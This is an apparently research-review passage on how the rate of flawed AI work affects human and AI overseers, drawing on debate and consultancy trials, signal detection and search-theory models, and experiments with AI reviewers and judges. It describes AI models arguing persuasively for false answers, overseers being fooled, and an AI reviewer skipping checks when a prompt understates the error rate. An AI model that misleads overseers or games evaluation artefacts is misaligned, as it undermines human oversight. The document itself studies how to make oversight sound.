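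The base rate does not appear in the formula. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues report their results using a quadratic score in place of the logarithms. This score simplifies to twice the difference between the two probabilities, so its maximum is 2. If the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts, it equals 2(r − f), which is balanced accuracy on a different scale. The measure therefore keeps the balanced test without implying anything about how often the AI is wrong.

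In a small trial with 100 maths problems and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on the format. A judge that saw no arguments scored 1.24, and consultancy scored between 0.28 and 0.37. Questioning the consultant seems to have made this judge easier to fool, since a judge that read a single argument without asking questions scored 1.23.

Even when the ASD is high, the judge may not improve on the AI's answers in practice, because that depends on the base rate. The measure also relies on AI models that argue for falsehoods on request, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that such arguments may not resemble real deception.

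### The case for and against an even split

The strongest reason to make half the cases wrong is that accuracy at a realistic base rate is a poor measure of a judge's ability. In Recchia's main study, a participant who rejected 11% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones would have scored 74%, and so would one who rejected 56% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. The first participant defers almost completely, while the second is a fairly capable overseer. A balanced test would have separated them, with scores of 53% and 68%. Reporting accuracy separately for right and wrong answers would also separate them, but at a low base rate the figure for wrong answers would be based on few cases.

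An even split also avoids assuming that future AI systems will be as truthful as current ones. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues criticise open consultancy for making that assumption. An AI's past accuracy on ordinary questions is a poor guide to how often it will mislead its overseers if it is trying to deceive them. Roger prefers open consultancy but still wants the judge to evaluate each argument as if the AI's side had been chosen at random. A judge who learned to trust the AI completely would give it full marks every time, so the AI would learn nothing more from training.

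The main drawback of an even split is that it removes much of what makes oversight difficult. People who know that an AI is usually right have good reason to defer to it, while judges who expect to be misled do not. In their trial, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues even warned the AI that questioned the consultant, in its prompt, that the consultant might not be honest. A good score under those conditions is evidence that the judge can recognise bad arguments when looking for them, but not that the judge would look for them after a long run of correct answers.

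Assigned errors also differ from an AI's own mistakes. Kenton and colleagues suggest that they fall on easier questions, and a model trained to be honest may argue badly for an answer it would not have given. Both differences probably make a balanced test too easy, but neither results from the 50% rate. An experimenter could reach 50% with the AI's own errors by collecting enough of them and discarding some of the correct answers.

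Michael raised the problem of judges who defer too early once a model becomes reasonably trustworthy, and suggested that supervisors might concentrate on cases where errors are likely. That could bring the share of wrong answers they see back towards 50%. A balanced test would then be closer to real use than it looks, but only for the cases that reach the supervisors, and only if the method for selecting those cases can already identify where errors are likely.

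## How should a rational overseer respond to a known base rate?

An overseer decides how long to look at each task and whether the evidence justifies a flag. An overseer who knows that flaws are rare, and who wants to limit both mistakes and wasted time, should spend less time on each task and require stronger evidence before flagging it. Both changes lower recall, even though the overseer is no less skilled. How far recall should fall depends on how harmful the mistakes are.

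### When to flag

Signal detection theory, the source of d′ and c, reduces the evidence in each task to one number, x, which stands for how suspicious the task looks. In the standard model, the values of x for clean tasks form a bell curve, and so do the values for flawed tasks. The two curves have the same width and overlap. Their peaks lie d′ standard deviations apart, the clean one at −d′/2 and the flawed one at +d′/2. The overseer flags every task whose x is above the criterion c, so recall is the part of the flawed curve above c and the false-alarm rate is the part of the clean curve above c:

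r = Φ(d′/2 − c)

f = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

The function Φ turns a position on the normal curve into a proportion, which reverses z.

To place c well, the overseer needs to know how strongly a given x points to a flaw. The *likelihood ratio* is the height of the flawed curve at x divided by the height of the clean curve, and for these curves it equals e^(d′x). At the midpoint it is 1, because that x is equally typical of both kinds of task. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a task is flawed, given the evidence, are

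[π/(1 − π)] × e^(d′x)

Flagging is the cheaper choice on average when these odds, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. So the overseer should flag when the likelihood ratio is greater than

β = [(1 − π)/π] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

The likelihood ratio at the criterion is e^(d′c), which gives the best criterion:

c = ln β / d′

*Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* (Maniscalco, Charles and Peters, 2024) derives the same rule from four payoffs, one for each outcome. In this version, the cost of a miss is the payoff for catching a flaw minus the payoff for missing it. If a flaw is expensive to fix even when caught, the cost of missing it is therefore less than the damage it does.

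When the two mistakes cost the same, β is simply the odds against a flaw. For an overseer with a d′ of 1.5, the best policy is then:

| Base rate | β | Best criterion | Recall | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | Accuracy of deference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 77% | 23% | 77% | 50% |
| 10% | 9 | 1.46 | 24% | 1.3% | 91.2% | 90% |
| 1% | 99 | 3.06 | 1% | 0.007% | 99.004% | 99% |

Recall drops from 77% to 1%, though the overseer can tell flawed work from clean work equally well in every row. In 100,000 tasks at a base rate of 1%, this overseer catches about ten of the 1,000 flaws and raises about seven false alarms. Leaving the criterion at zero would catch 773 flaws but raise some 22,400 false alarms, which is far worse if each false alarm does as much harm as a miss. An overseer who can move the criterion never does worse than deference, but at a base rate of 1% it does only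 slightly better.

Misses and false alarms are rarely equally bad. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, β at a base rate of 1% returns to 1 and recall to 77%. The next table gives recall, then the false-alarm rate, for the same overseer under three weightings of the two errors.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | π = 50% | π = 10% | π = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77%, 23% | 24%, 1.3% | 1%, 0.007% |
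| 9 | 99%, 76% | 77%, 23% | 20%, 0.9% |
| 99 | over 99.9%, 99% | 99%, 80% | 77%, 23% |

The same pair of figures appears three times on the diagonal because the costs and the base rate affect the criterion only through β. At a base rate of 1% and a cost of 99, the overseer raises 29 false alarms for every flaw it catches. This is the right policy when one catch is worth 99 false alarms, so a precision of 3% here doesn't mean the overseer is incompetent.

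Weaker overseers should move their criterion further, because the optimal criterion c is ln β divided by d′. As the base rate falls from 50% to 10% at equal costs, recall at the optimal criterion falls from 93% to 78% for an overseer with a d′ of 3, and from 69% to 4% for one with a d′ of 1. A moderate difference in skill can therefore look like a large difference in effort.

Maniscalco and colleagues caution that a criterion is optimal only for a particular goal. Balanced accuracy, for example, does not depend on π, so an overseer who wants to maximise it should keep c at zero at every base rate. At a base rate of 10%, the accuracy-maximising overseer in the example has a balanced accuracy of 61%, compared with 77% for an overseer who never moves the criterion. Their ordinary accuracies are 91% and 77% respectively. An experimenter who asks for accurate verdicts but ranks overseers by balanced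 accuracy therefore penalises those who followed the instructions.

### How long to look

The bell-curve model takes the evidence as given. Lijo models the time an overseer spends gathering it. Suppose that a draft contains a flaw and that finding it takes κ minutes on average. If the overseer checks for V minutes, the chance of finding the flaw is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

With κ = 5, an overseer finds 63% of flaws in five minutes of checking, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen, so each extra minute yields fewer flaws than the one before.

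The formula comes from the search for submarines. *Search Theory* (Richardson, 1986) traces the field to the mathematician B. O. Koopman and his colleagues in a US Navy research group during the Second World War. *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (Engler, 1970) explains the exponential by treating a searcher's path as many short stretches in random places, each with the same small chance of revealing the target. The chance that all of them miss it therefore shrinks exponentially as the path gets longer.

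Koopman then asked how to divide a limited search between two regions. Under the best plan, the searcher ignores the less promising region unless the probability of finding the target there, per unit of area, passes a threshold. Above the threshold, the effort to spend there grows with the logarithm of that probability. Koopman set this out in a confidential 1946 report, and Koopman (1957) published similar results using new methods. Lijo's checking problem is the special case with one region, where the alternative to searching is saving the time.

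To find the best checking time, compare the cost and benefit of one more minute. It costs a minute. Its benefit is the chance that it turns up a flaw, πe^(−V/κ)/κ, multiplied by what a catch saves, which is the cost of an escaped flaw minus the cost of repairing a found one. Checking stops being worthwhile when the two are equal. That gives a threshold, q†, and a best checking time:

q† = κ / (cost of an escape − cost of a repair)

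V = κ ln(π/q†)

If the base rate is below q†, the overseer should not check at all. Above it, putting the best time into the detection formula gives recall:

r = 1 − q†/π

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and an escaped flaw takes up 600 minutes. The threshold is then 5/(600 − 10), or 0.85%.

| Base rate | Best checking time | Recall | Flaws that escape, per 1,000 tasks |
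|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20.4 minutes | 98% | 8.5 |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 50 seconds | 15% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 5 |

As the base rate falls, recall drops from 98% to 15%, but the number of escaped flaws stays the same. This is because the overseer stops checking when the remaining risk no longer justifies another minute, and that level of risk doesn't depend on the base rate. Lijo concludes that a better AI model shortens review without reducing the number of flaws left in reviewed work, until the model is so reliable that nobody should review its work. In the range where checking is worthwhile, each tenfold drop in the base rate saves 11.5 minutes per task.

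Faster checking improves quality. If better tools halved κ to 2.5 minutes, q† would also halve, and the best recall at a base rate of 1% would rise from 15% to 58%.

### The cost of believing the wrong rate

These rules use the rate that the overseer believes. If the true rate is m times the believed one, Lijo shows that the mistake costs, on average,

κ(m − 1 − ln m)

minutes per task, provided the overseer does some checking under both rates. An overseer who trusts the AI too much has an m above 1, and one who trusts it too little has an m below 1.

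An overseer who believes the base rate is 1% when it is really 10% checks for 50 seconds instead of 12.3 minutes and lets about 85 flaws escape per 1,000 tasks instead of 8.5. The extra escapes add 45 minutes of lost time per task and the shorter check saves 11.5, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes. An overseer who believes the base rate is 10% when it is really 1% wastes 11.5 minutes per task on the longer check but prevents escapes that would lose 4.5 minutes, for a net loss of 7 minutes. Over-trust loses more time because escapes multiply by m, whereas checking time changes only with the logarithm of m. Over-trust is also harder to notice, since anyone who times the reviewers will see the over-trusting one finish about 12 minutes sooner.

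Lijo advises erring on the side of paranoia, which is sound when misses do the most harm, but not always. The search model has no false alarms, so an overseer who is too suspicious wastes time but never rejects good work. In the flagging model with d′ = 1.5, over-trust and over-suspicion are almost equally harmful if misses and false alarms count equally. Believing the base rate is 1% when it is 10% adds 10.7 mistakes per 1,000 tasks, and the reverse adds 10.9. If a miss is as bad as 99 false alarms, over-trust again does between four and five times as much harm as over-suspicion.

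### What the models assume

The formula c = ln β/d′ assumes bell curves of equal width, whereas the rule for β requires only a likelihood ratio for whatever the overseer sees. The 1% recall figure is particularly fragile because it depends on the far tail of the flawed curve, where flaws look at least 2.3 standard deviations more suspicious than a typical one. Planted flaws may not follow a bell curve. If one in five is blatant, such as code that does not run, a sensible overseer will catch at least 20% of flaws, however rare flaws are. The model therefore predicts the direction of the change more reliably than the exact recall.

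Lijo's model assumes that a draft has at most one flaw that matters, that there are no false alarms, and that repairs work. It also assumes that the overseer decides in advance how long to check, so as to minimise the expected total time, including time that other people lose later. Richardson, writing about search in general, said that many problems involving multiple targets and false targets remained unsolved.

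Some of these assumptions matter little. If the overseer stops as soon as a flaw turns up, escapes fall from 0.84% of tasks at a base rate of 2% to 0.60% at 30% instead of staying constant, but recall in the worked example changes by less than one percentage point. The assumption of an exponential detection curve matters more. Lijo tried curves in which finding a flaw gets easier or harder during the check, and the logarithmic rule failed for both. For any curve, an overseer who believes in a lower rate never gains by checking longer, so over-trust can't leave fewer flaws in the work.

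A finite checklist changes the best policy. In Lijo's experiment with an AI reviewer, each brief contains nine figures, and looking up all nine exposes any planted error. If the error is equally likely to be in each figure, every lookup is worth the same, so the best policy is to check everything or nothing. The prompt counted a lookup as 3 minutes and an escaped error as 600. A full check takes 27 minutes, so it is worthwhile when more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts contain an error. The best policy's recall jumps from zero to 100% at that rate, and the AI reviewer did switch near it.

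The two decisions also interact, which neither model includes. An overseer who looks for less time collects less evidence, so the bell curves move closer together and d′ falls. If each piece of evidence is independent and equally informative, a quarter of the evidence gives half the d′. For the overseer with a d′ of 1.5, that would reduce recall at the best threshold from 24% to about 0.5%, given a base rate of 10% and misses and false alarms that are equally bad. Measured d′ can therefore drop when flaws are rare because a rational overseer spends less time looking for them.

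### Why an experiment must state its costs

Recall at a low base rate depends so heavily on the stakes that it means little without them. Keeping κ at 5 minutes and a repair at 10, the best recall in the search model is:

| Cost of an escaped flaw | Threshold q† | π = 50% | π = 10% | π = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 hours | 0.85% | 98% | 92% | 15% |
| 100 hours | 0.08% | 99.8% | 99% | 92% |

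At a base rate of 1%, the same competent overseer could have a recall of zero, 15% or 92%, depending on how bad they think a missed flaw would be. If participants with a recall of 15% thought a missed flaw would waste ten hours, they would have been doing their job well, and it would be wrong to conclude that people are poor at catching rare flaws.

Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, note that signal detection studies often give outcomes no specific value beyond telling participants whether they were right. Participants then rely on their own expectations, and their attitude to risk may also shift their decision criterion. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes shallow review as "the rational response" when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. They are remote in most experiments, since nobody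 will ship the code with the planted bug. A participant on a flat fee loses nothing by missing it, so a purely selfish participant would spend no time checking.

A bonus for each correct answer, like the $15 that Recchia and colleagues paid, penalizes misses and false alarms equally. If a quarter of the answers being checked are wrong, an overseer with a d′ of 1.5 would earn the most by catching only about half of the wrong ones. That may be a poor policy for a hospital or a court, where a miss could be far worse than an unnecessary check, and the fault would lie with the payment scheme.

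The experimenter also cannot work out the costs afterwards from the flags alone, because the observed criterion gives only β, which combines the believed rate with the cost ratio. The code reviewer in the opening example, with 80% recall and 10% false alarms at a base rate of 10%, has a β of about 1.6. This reviewer may know the true rate and regard a miss as 5.6 times as bad as a false alarm, or may regard the two errors as equally bad and believe that 39% of the changes are flawed. The remedy would be to discuss the stakes in the first case and to correct the belief in the second.

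The same uncertainty affects published results. In the study by Dong and colleagues, teaching experts caught 44% of the altered scores, with a d′ of about 1.1. At that test's base rate of just under 25%, an overseer with the same d′ who wanted to maximise accuracy would have caught only about a third. By that standard the experts were slightly too suspicious, although it was the researchers who decided which ratings counted as a flag.

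Chen and colleagues explicitly base the choice of criterion on how harmful each kind of error is. They gave AI overseers recommendations with or without a detailed account of how the assistant had reached them. In one condition, adding the account lowered the overseers' miss rate from 1.4% to zero but raised their false-alarm rate from 39% to 60%. In 1,000 tasks at the test's base rate of 50%, that means 7 fewer misses and 105 more false alarms, so the account is worth adding only if a miss is at least 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. If the overseers behaved the same way at a base rate of 10%, a miss would have to be 135 times as harmful, and at 1% nearly 1,500 times.

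If an enriched test uses the same error penalties as real use, the overseer may flag tasks more readily than it should in real use. Suppose that 1% of real tasks are flawed and a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The overseer with a d′ of 1.5 should then flag 77% of flawed tasks and 23% of clean ones. Told the same penalties in a test where half the tasks are flawed, this overseer should flag almost everything. To produce the real-world criterion, the experimenter would have to say that the two errors are equally bad, which keeps β at 1. This adjustment only works if the overseer knows the test rate and responds to penalties as the model prescribes, and Lynn and colleagues report that people do not easily adapt their criterion to payoffs.

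The prompt can at least state an AI overseer's costs, as it did for Lijo's reviewer. Anyone can then calculate the threshold at which checking should begin and compare the reviewer's behaviour with it. Lijo accepts that a reviewer that does the arithmetic in its prompt is following instructions. The result therefore applies to real deployments whose prompts state the costs, but it is much weaker evidence about an overseer that has to judge the stakes for itself.

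## What do people and AI overseers do as flaws become rare?

As flaws become rare, people spend less time checking and want stronger evidence before flagging, which is the same direction a rational overseer would move. AI overseers can react sharply to an error rate stated in their prompt, but there is little sign that they demand stronger evidence merely because most of the work is sound. In most tests so far, their more common fault is flagging too much sound work, which does the most damage when flaws are rare.

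### The low-prevalence effect

The evidence on people comes mostly from visual search, in which someone looks at an image and reports whether it contains a target. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%, and the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) lists later experiments that found the same effect with letters, driving hazards, baggage X-rays, skin lesions and mammograms.

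Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, measured it in 141 students, who looked for a letter T among 24 similar shapes. Each student did one block of trials at each base rate:

| | Targets in 50% of displays | Targets in 10% of displays |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 58% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 0.4% |
| Time spent on displays without a target | 6.5 seconds | 4.9 seconds |

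These averages imply a d′ of about 2.3 at the higher rate and 2.4 at the lower one, so the students told targets from non-targets about equally well at both rates. Their criterion rose from 0.93 to 1.45. If misses and false alarms were equally bad, the best criterion would have been 0 at the higher rate and about 0.95 at the lower one. By that standard, the students were too reluctant to report a target at both rates, and they raised their criterion only a little over half as much as they should have.

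People vary widely in how many rare targets they find. Peltier and Becker describe an earlier sample of 40 people in which three found none of the rare targets and eight found all of them. Combining several people's answers helps only to a limited extent, because rarity biases their answers in the same direction. Epping and colleagues found the same pattern in the pooled labels of crowds.

Experts show the effect too. The review *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes an experiment in which radiologists read 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, in two settings. They read the images as a set, and also slipped into a hospital's ordinary screening work over many months, where only three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer. During ordinary screening, misses more than doubled, to about 30%, and false alarms fell somewhat. Wolfe reports similar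 results for newly trained airport screeners and for cytologists, who examine cells for signs of cervical cancer.

The two mammogram settings differed in more than the base rate, since a radiologist reading a test set knows that no patient is waiting for the result. But that difference would presumably make radiologists more careful in the clinic. Wolfe suggests that the rarity of cancer may cause perhaps half of all screening errors.

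### Why people miss rare targets

The leading account, by Wolfe and Van Wert, is that when targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and require more evidence before reporting a target. Eye-tracking studies support both claims, according to *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026). People often never look directly at a rare target, and when they do, they are more likely to dismiss it.

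Judging roughly from Peltier and Becker's figures, stopping the search early would explain a little over half of the drop in targets found. Under the exponential search formula, someone who finds 58% of targets in 6.5 seconds would find 48% in 4.9 seconds, but the students found 40%. When targets were rare, students who spent longer on empty displays also tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.79.

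Kunar and colleagues note that forcing people to answer more slowly does little to reduce the effect. This is only weak evidence against early stopping as the whole explanation, because people who have to wait before answering may not spend that time searching.

Fleck and Mitroff proposed another explanation in 2007, that people see the rare target but press the "absent" key out of habit. In their experiment, the effect disappeared when people could correct their last answer. Peltier and Becker report that other teams, including their own, failed to reproduce this result.

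Dewis and colleagues tested a newer idea, that people miss rare targets because their minds wander. Their 60 participants each searched 1,420 displays for a coloured T among Ls. Targets appeared in 10% of displays for 27 participants and in 50% for the other 33. After a randomly chosen quarter of the displays, participants answered whether they had just been thinking about the search or about something else. They were never told whether their search answers were right, so they could not infer a lapse of attention from a mistake.

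On displays with a target, people whose minds had wandered were less accurate, with a coefficient of −0.72 on the log-odds scale (interval −0.83 to −0.60). Mind wandering reduced accuracy more in the 10% group than in the 50% group, and the 10% group also reported it more often on these displays. Dewis and colleagues then compared statistical models of accuracy on these displays. The best model included mind wandering and left out the base rate. Bayes factors, which compare how well two models explain the data, favored it by about eight to ten times over the models that included the base rate, and by more than 1,000 times over every model without mind wandering.

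Dewis and colleagues conclude, more cautiously than their paper's title suggests, that rarity probably makes minds wander and also has some direct effect on performance. The caution is justified because each participant worked at only one base rate, and the models give every participant an individual baseline accuracy. Those baselines can account for a difference between the two groups, so a model without the base rate can fit well even if the base rate matters. On a second measure of fit, based on predictive accuracy, the differences between the models with and without the base rate were within two standard errors.

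Dewis and colleagues found a clear increase in mind wandering only on displays with a target. This is also puzzling, because people cannot know in advance whether the next display contains a target, so boredom should distract them equally on both kinds of display. Perhaps seeing or missing the target influenced what people reported about their thoughts.

Mind wandering also fails to explain the rest of the low-prevalence effect. In this experiment it went with more false alarms and slower responses on empty displays, whereas rarity brings fewer false alarms and faster responses:

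| | Misses | False alarms | Time on clean items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter criterion | More | Fewer | About the same |
| Earlier stopping | More | Same or slightly fewer | Shorter |
| Mind wandering | More | More | Longer |
| What happens when targets are rare | More | Fewer | Shorter |

A stricter criterion and earlier stopping together produce the observed pattern. Mind wandering may well cause additional misses. Dewis and colleagues think they underestimated it, because asking participants about their thoughts so often probably kept them focused.

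How much people think is at stake also matters. In Kunar and colleagues' experiments, signing a pledge to do their best reduced the effect when people searched for letters but not when they searched mammograms for cancer. Explaining the medical importance of the task did reduce misses on mammograms. A rational overseer who came to see misses as more harmful would also miss fewer flaws.

### From images to code and arguments

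There is little direct evidence about AI-written work. Recchia and colleagues, Dong and colleagues, and Dissanayake and colleagues all had people check AI output, but each main experiment used a single error rate, so none can show how recall changes with that rate. A medical study cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation. Doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors, which is worrying, but the study doesn't show that rarity caused the low recall.

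Early stopping is the part of the effect most likely to carry over to code review. A long code change has many places where a bug could be, and the reviewer has no clear sign that the search is complete. Reviewers are also more tempted to stop early because it saves them minutes or hours rather than two seconds. Mind wandering seems at least as likely during an hour of reading as during a five-second search.

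The change in criterion is harder to predict. A code reviewer who rejects a change normally has to name the bug, and if a failing test can demonstrate it, the standard of evidence can't vary much. A weak step in a legal argument is more like a shadow on a mammogram. The reviewer may notice it and still decide that it is probably fine, and will do so more often after months without a serious error.

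The effect may not occur everywhere. In Levine and colleagues' lie-detection experiments, judges' recall and false-alarm rates showed no sign of changing much as lies became rarer. This may be because people can barely recognise lies. Bond and DePaulo's pooled figures imply a d′ of only 0.2, and someone who cannot recognise lies cannot notice that they have become rare. The same could happen with errors too subtle for the overseer to detect, unless someone else reveals the rate.

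Search experiments are therefore a reasonable guide to the direction of the change among people who can recognise the flaws, but not to its size. The 23-point rise in misses came from people looking at pictures for a few seconds, so it is not an estimate for engineers reading code.

### An AI reviewer told the error rate

An AI overseer doesn't get bored, and it often judges each task in a separate session with no memory of the others. When it does, even a thousand clean tasks in a row have no effect on its next verdict, and it can learn the base rate only from its training or its prompt. An experimenter can therefore study directly how the believed rate affects verdicts by changing the rate stated in the prompt.

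Lijo did this in the experiment on financial briefs. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, received drafts that gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies. For each of the nine figures, it could call a tool that showed the correct value from the company's filing. Lijo counted these lookups as a measure of effort. The prompt included the drafter's error rate and the costs, which meant that a full check would break even at an error rate of 4.5%.

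In the first part of the experiment, the stated error rate was accurate. At 2%, the reviewer checked nothing in about three-quarters of the reviews. It checked every figure in 54% of reviews at 5%, and in all of them at 10% and above. Across all 120 reviews, 96% had either no lookups or nine. Average effort rose with the logarithm of the error rate, roughly as the search model predicts, but hardly any individual review followed that curve. The reviewer seems to have compared the costs given in the prompt and acted on the result. At 2%, all 20 reviews with at most one lookup included a written comparison of costs.

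This all-or-nothing policy fell slightly short of the best one. When Lijo fixed the number of lookups, the reviewer caught 32% of planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine. The reviewer was fairly good at picking out suspicious figures, so the first lookup caught about three times as many errors as the average lookup. At a 5% error rate, a single lookup would have saved a net 6.6 minutes per draft compared with not checking, while a full check would have saved only 3 minutes.

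In the second part, 12 of 40 drafts contained a wrong figure, and Lijo changed only what the prompt stated about the drafter:

| Statement in the prompt | Reviews with no lookups | Wrong figures missed | Share of all briefs left with a wrong figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate of 30% (true) | 0 of 40 | 0 of 12 | 0% |
| Error rate of 3% | 29 of 40 | 9 of 12 | 22.5% |
| Error rate of 3%, plus a warning to treat it as unverified | At least 26 of 40 | 7 of 12 | 17.5% |

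One false number in the prompt reduced recall from 100% to 25% on the same drafts. The reviewer's choice made sense given the prompt's time figures. If only 3% of drafts had been wrong, skipping the check would have lost 18 minutes on average, compared with 27 for doing it.

The loss came entirely from reduced effort. The reviewer corrected the draft all 20 times it looked up a figure that exposed the error. The 16 errors it missed were all in drafts where it had not looked up the relevant figure. This resembles early stopping in people, but the reviewer's criterion for calling something an error did not change. A criterion matters little in this task because a lookup settles whether a figure is right.

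The warning made no clear difference. In 26 of the 40 reviews with the warning, the reviewer described the 3% error rate as unverified and then checked nothing. Lijo cites a study of AI code review in which removing misleading information restored detection, so deleting a doubtful error rate from the prompt may work better than adding a caveat. The reviewer checked every figure in all 20 drafts when Lijo gave it no information about the drafter.

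The experiment tested only one model on one kind of task, with the costs written into the prompt. Lijo worked alone, on a personal subscription, and designed the study to detect only large effects. He fixed the hypotheses and analysis code before the main run but did not lodge them with an outside registry. Lijo acknowledges that there were too few flawed drafts at the lowest error rates to show whether AI reviewers have a low-prevalence effect like the one in people.

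Other experiments have given AI overseers hints about how reliable the work is, but usually not a number. Lijo searched the literature up to October 2026 and lists the numerical error rate, set by the experimenter, among the study's new features. It would therefore be especially useful for someone else to repeat the study with several models.

### When false alarms rise and detection does not

Chen and colleagues studied how an AI overseer's criterion can shift even when the work and the evidence stay the same. In each of their 19 tasks, a user listed several requirements, an assistant recommended a restaurant, and the overseer accepted or rejected the recommendation after reading excerpts from customer reviews. Half of the recommendations broke one requirement, and the excerpts for those always included the one that showed the violation.

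The experimenters varied the assistant's account of its work. Some overseers saw only the recommendation. Others also saw a short summary of steps or a detailed walkthrough of every requirement. The most elaborate account also included an explicit statement that the assistant had verified the requirement that a flawed recommendation broke.

One might expect such assurances to lull an overseer into accepting bad work. That did not happen. The five models together caught 99.3% of the flawed recommendations with no account and 100% with the most elaborate one, and in 98% of these catches they named the right requirement. The change came in their treatment of correct recommendations:

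| Overseer | False alarms with no account | False alarms with the most elaborate account |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% | 37% |

The criterion, averaged over the models, moved from −0.94 to −1.58, towards more flagging, while d′ stayed between 2.3 and 2.7. A longer account makes more claims, and the overseers often rejected a recommendation because they could not confirm one of them. In about 60% of false alarms, the overseer said it could not tell which restaurant a review described. Labelling each review with its restaurant eliminated that complaint and cut Qwen's false-alarm rate with the most elaborate account from 96% to 65%. Even with labels, false alarms still rose with the detail of the account in the three models other than Claude.

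The overseer's confidence may not help identify wrong rejections. Qwen reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

The evidence that d′ stayed flat is weaker than the evidence that false alarms rose. When an overseer catches nearly every flaw, tiny differences in recall change d′ a lot, and an increase from 99.5% to 99.9% adds 0.5. The experiment shows that false alarms can rise steeply with no loss of detection when the evidence is in plain view, but not how an elaborate account would affect detection of a well-hidden flaw.

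Chen and colleagues never varied the base rate, but their results matter more when flaws are rare. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best criterion at a base rate of 50% is zero. These overseers' criterion was below zero even with no account, so they flagged too readily. At a base rate of 10%, an overseer with a d′ of 2.4 should have a criterion of about +0.9. If it instead behaved as these overseers did on average, 22% of its flags would be correct with no account and 16% with the most elaborate one.

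Evidence from a real system suggests that AI overseers don't make this correction by themselves. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes 21 AI evaluators that checked the output of an educational AI system, where real failures were rare. On a benchmark of 2,482 cases, they raised 4,002 flags, of which only 24 were correct, a precision of 0.6%. After the developers recalibrated them, they raised 88 flags, of which 43 were correct. A stricter criterion alone can't explain the improvement, since it would not have increased the number of real failures found. Still, before recalibration, the evaluators raised thousands of false flags even though failures were rare.

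### Context as a hint about the base rate

A prompt can suggest how often to expect flaws without giving a number. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, asked eight AI models whether pieces of code had security flaws, and changed only the surrounding text. One comparison attributed the same code to either a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer. Others changed how the prompt framed the task, or whether it said an earlier check had found the code safe.

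Alarming context usually made the models flag more, and reassuring context made them flag less. Recall and false alarms moved by nearly equal amounts, so precision barely changed. Models often switched from "safe" to "vulnerable" without identifying the actual flaw. An evaluation that scores only the verdict would count such a switch as a successful detection.

Shahriar and colleagues treat all of this as bias, but part of it could be reasonable. If junior developers really write more flawed code, an overseer who learns the author's rank should change its criterion, just as it should for a stated error rate. Two results are harder to defend. Some models flagged more code when what they were told about the author or the earlier check should have reassured them. The framing of the task also had a larger average effect than either the author or the earlier check, though it carries no information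 about how likely the code is to be flawed. Where the framing mentioned the consequences of a mistake, a shift could still be rational, because those consequences affect the criterion too.

Changes to the instructions can have the same effect. Fox and colleagues gave an AI judge 300 medical texts, 156 of them with an error, and compared two prompts that were identical except that one included a question about whether the text was complete. Adding this question raised detection from 88% to 97% and false alarms from 53% to 73%. The area under the ROC curve was about 0.80 with either prompt, so the judge flagged more texts without getting better at telling sound texts from flawed ones.

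Earlier work in the same session also affects how readily an AI overseer flags errors. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026), three AI models checked step-by-step solutions to maths problems. In some conditions, the model's context already held a finished exchange in which it had checked a different solution and responded to a request to repair it. Compared with an unrelated exchange of the same length, this lowered the false-alarm rate by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points in every combination of the three models and five prompt wordings. The criterion rose each time, with no reliable change in d′. Detection fell slightly, by no more than 1.6 percentage points with the main wording.

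One model, Ministral-3-14B, wrongly flagged 4 to 6 percentage points fewer correct solutions after an example with a real error than after an example without one. If it had been learning a base rate from the example, it should have flagged more after finding an error. Mazaheri and Mazaheri do not rule out some adjustment to a perceived base rate, because the flawed examples also differed in content and difficulty. Even so, the model became more lenient after finding an error, which is not how a person would respond to rarity.

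Models also differ in whether their criterion responds to plain instructions. In the same study, a strongly worded request for leniency lowered false alarms by 14 points in Ministral-3-14B and 4 points in Qwen3.6-27B. The 2-point drop in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B could have been chance, but its false alarms rose by 12 points when the prompt asked for strictness. Two Gemma 4 models showed no clear response to either request. Telling an AI overseer that errors are rare therefore may not change its behaviour, and experimenters have to check by giving it the same tasks under different stated rates.

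## How do overseers learn the base rate, and how can they exploit it?

Overseers can form a belief about the base rate from what the experimenter tells them, from feedback after each verdict, or from how many flaws they think they have found. An AI overseer can also take a rate from its prompt, or learn from its training examples how readily to flag flaws.

Overseers in real use also form a view of how often the work is flawed, and they should act on it, so learning the rate during an evaluation isn't cheating. It becomes a problem when overseers score better by learning something that is true only of the test, such as an inflated rate or a fixed number of flaws per session.

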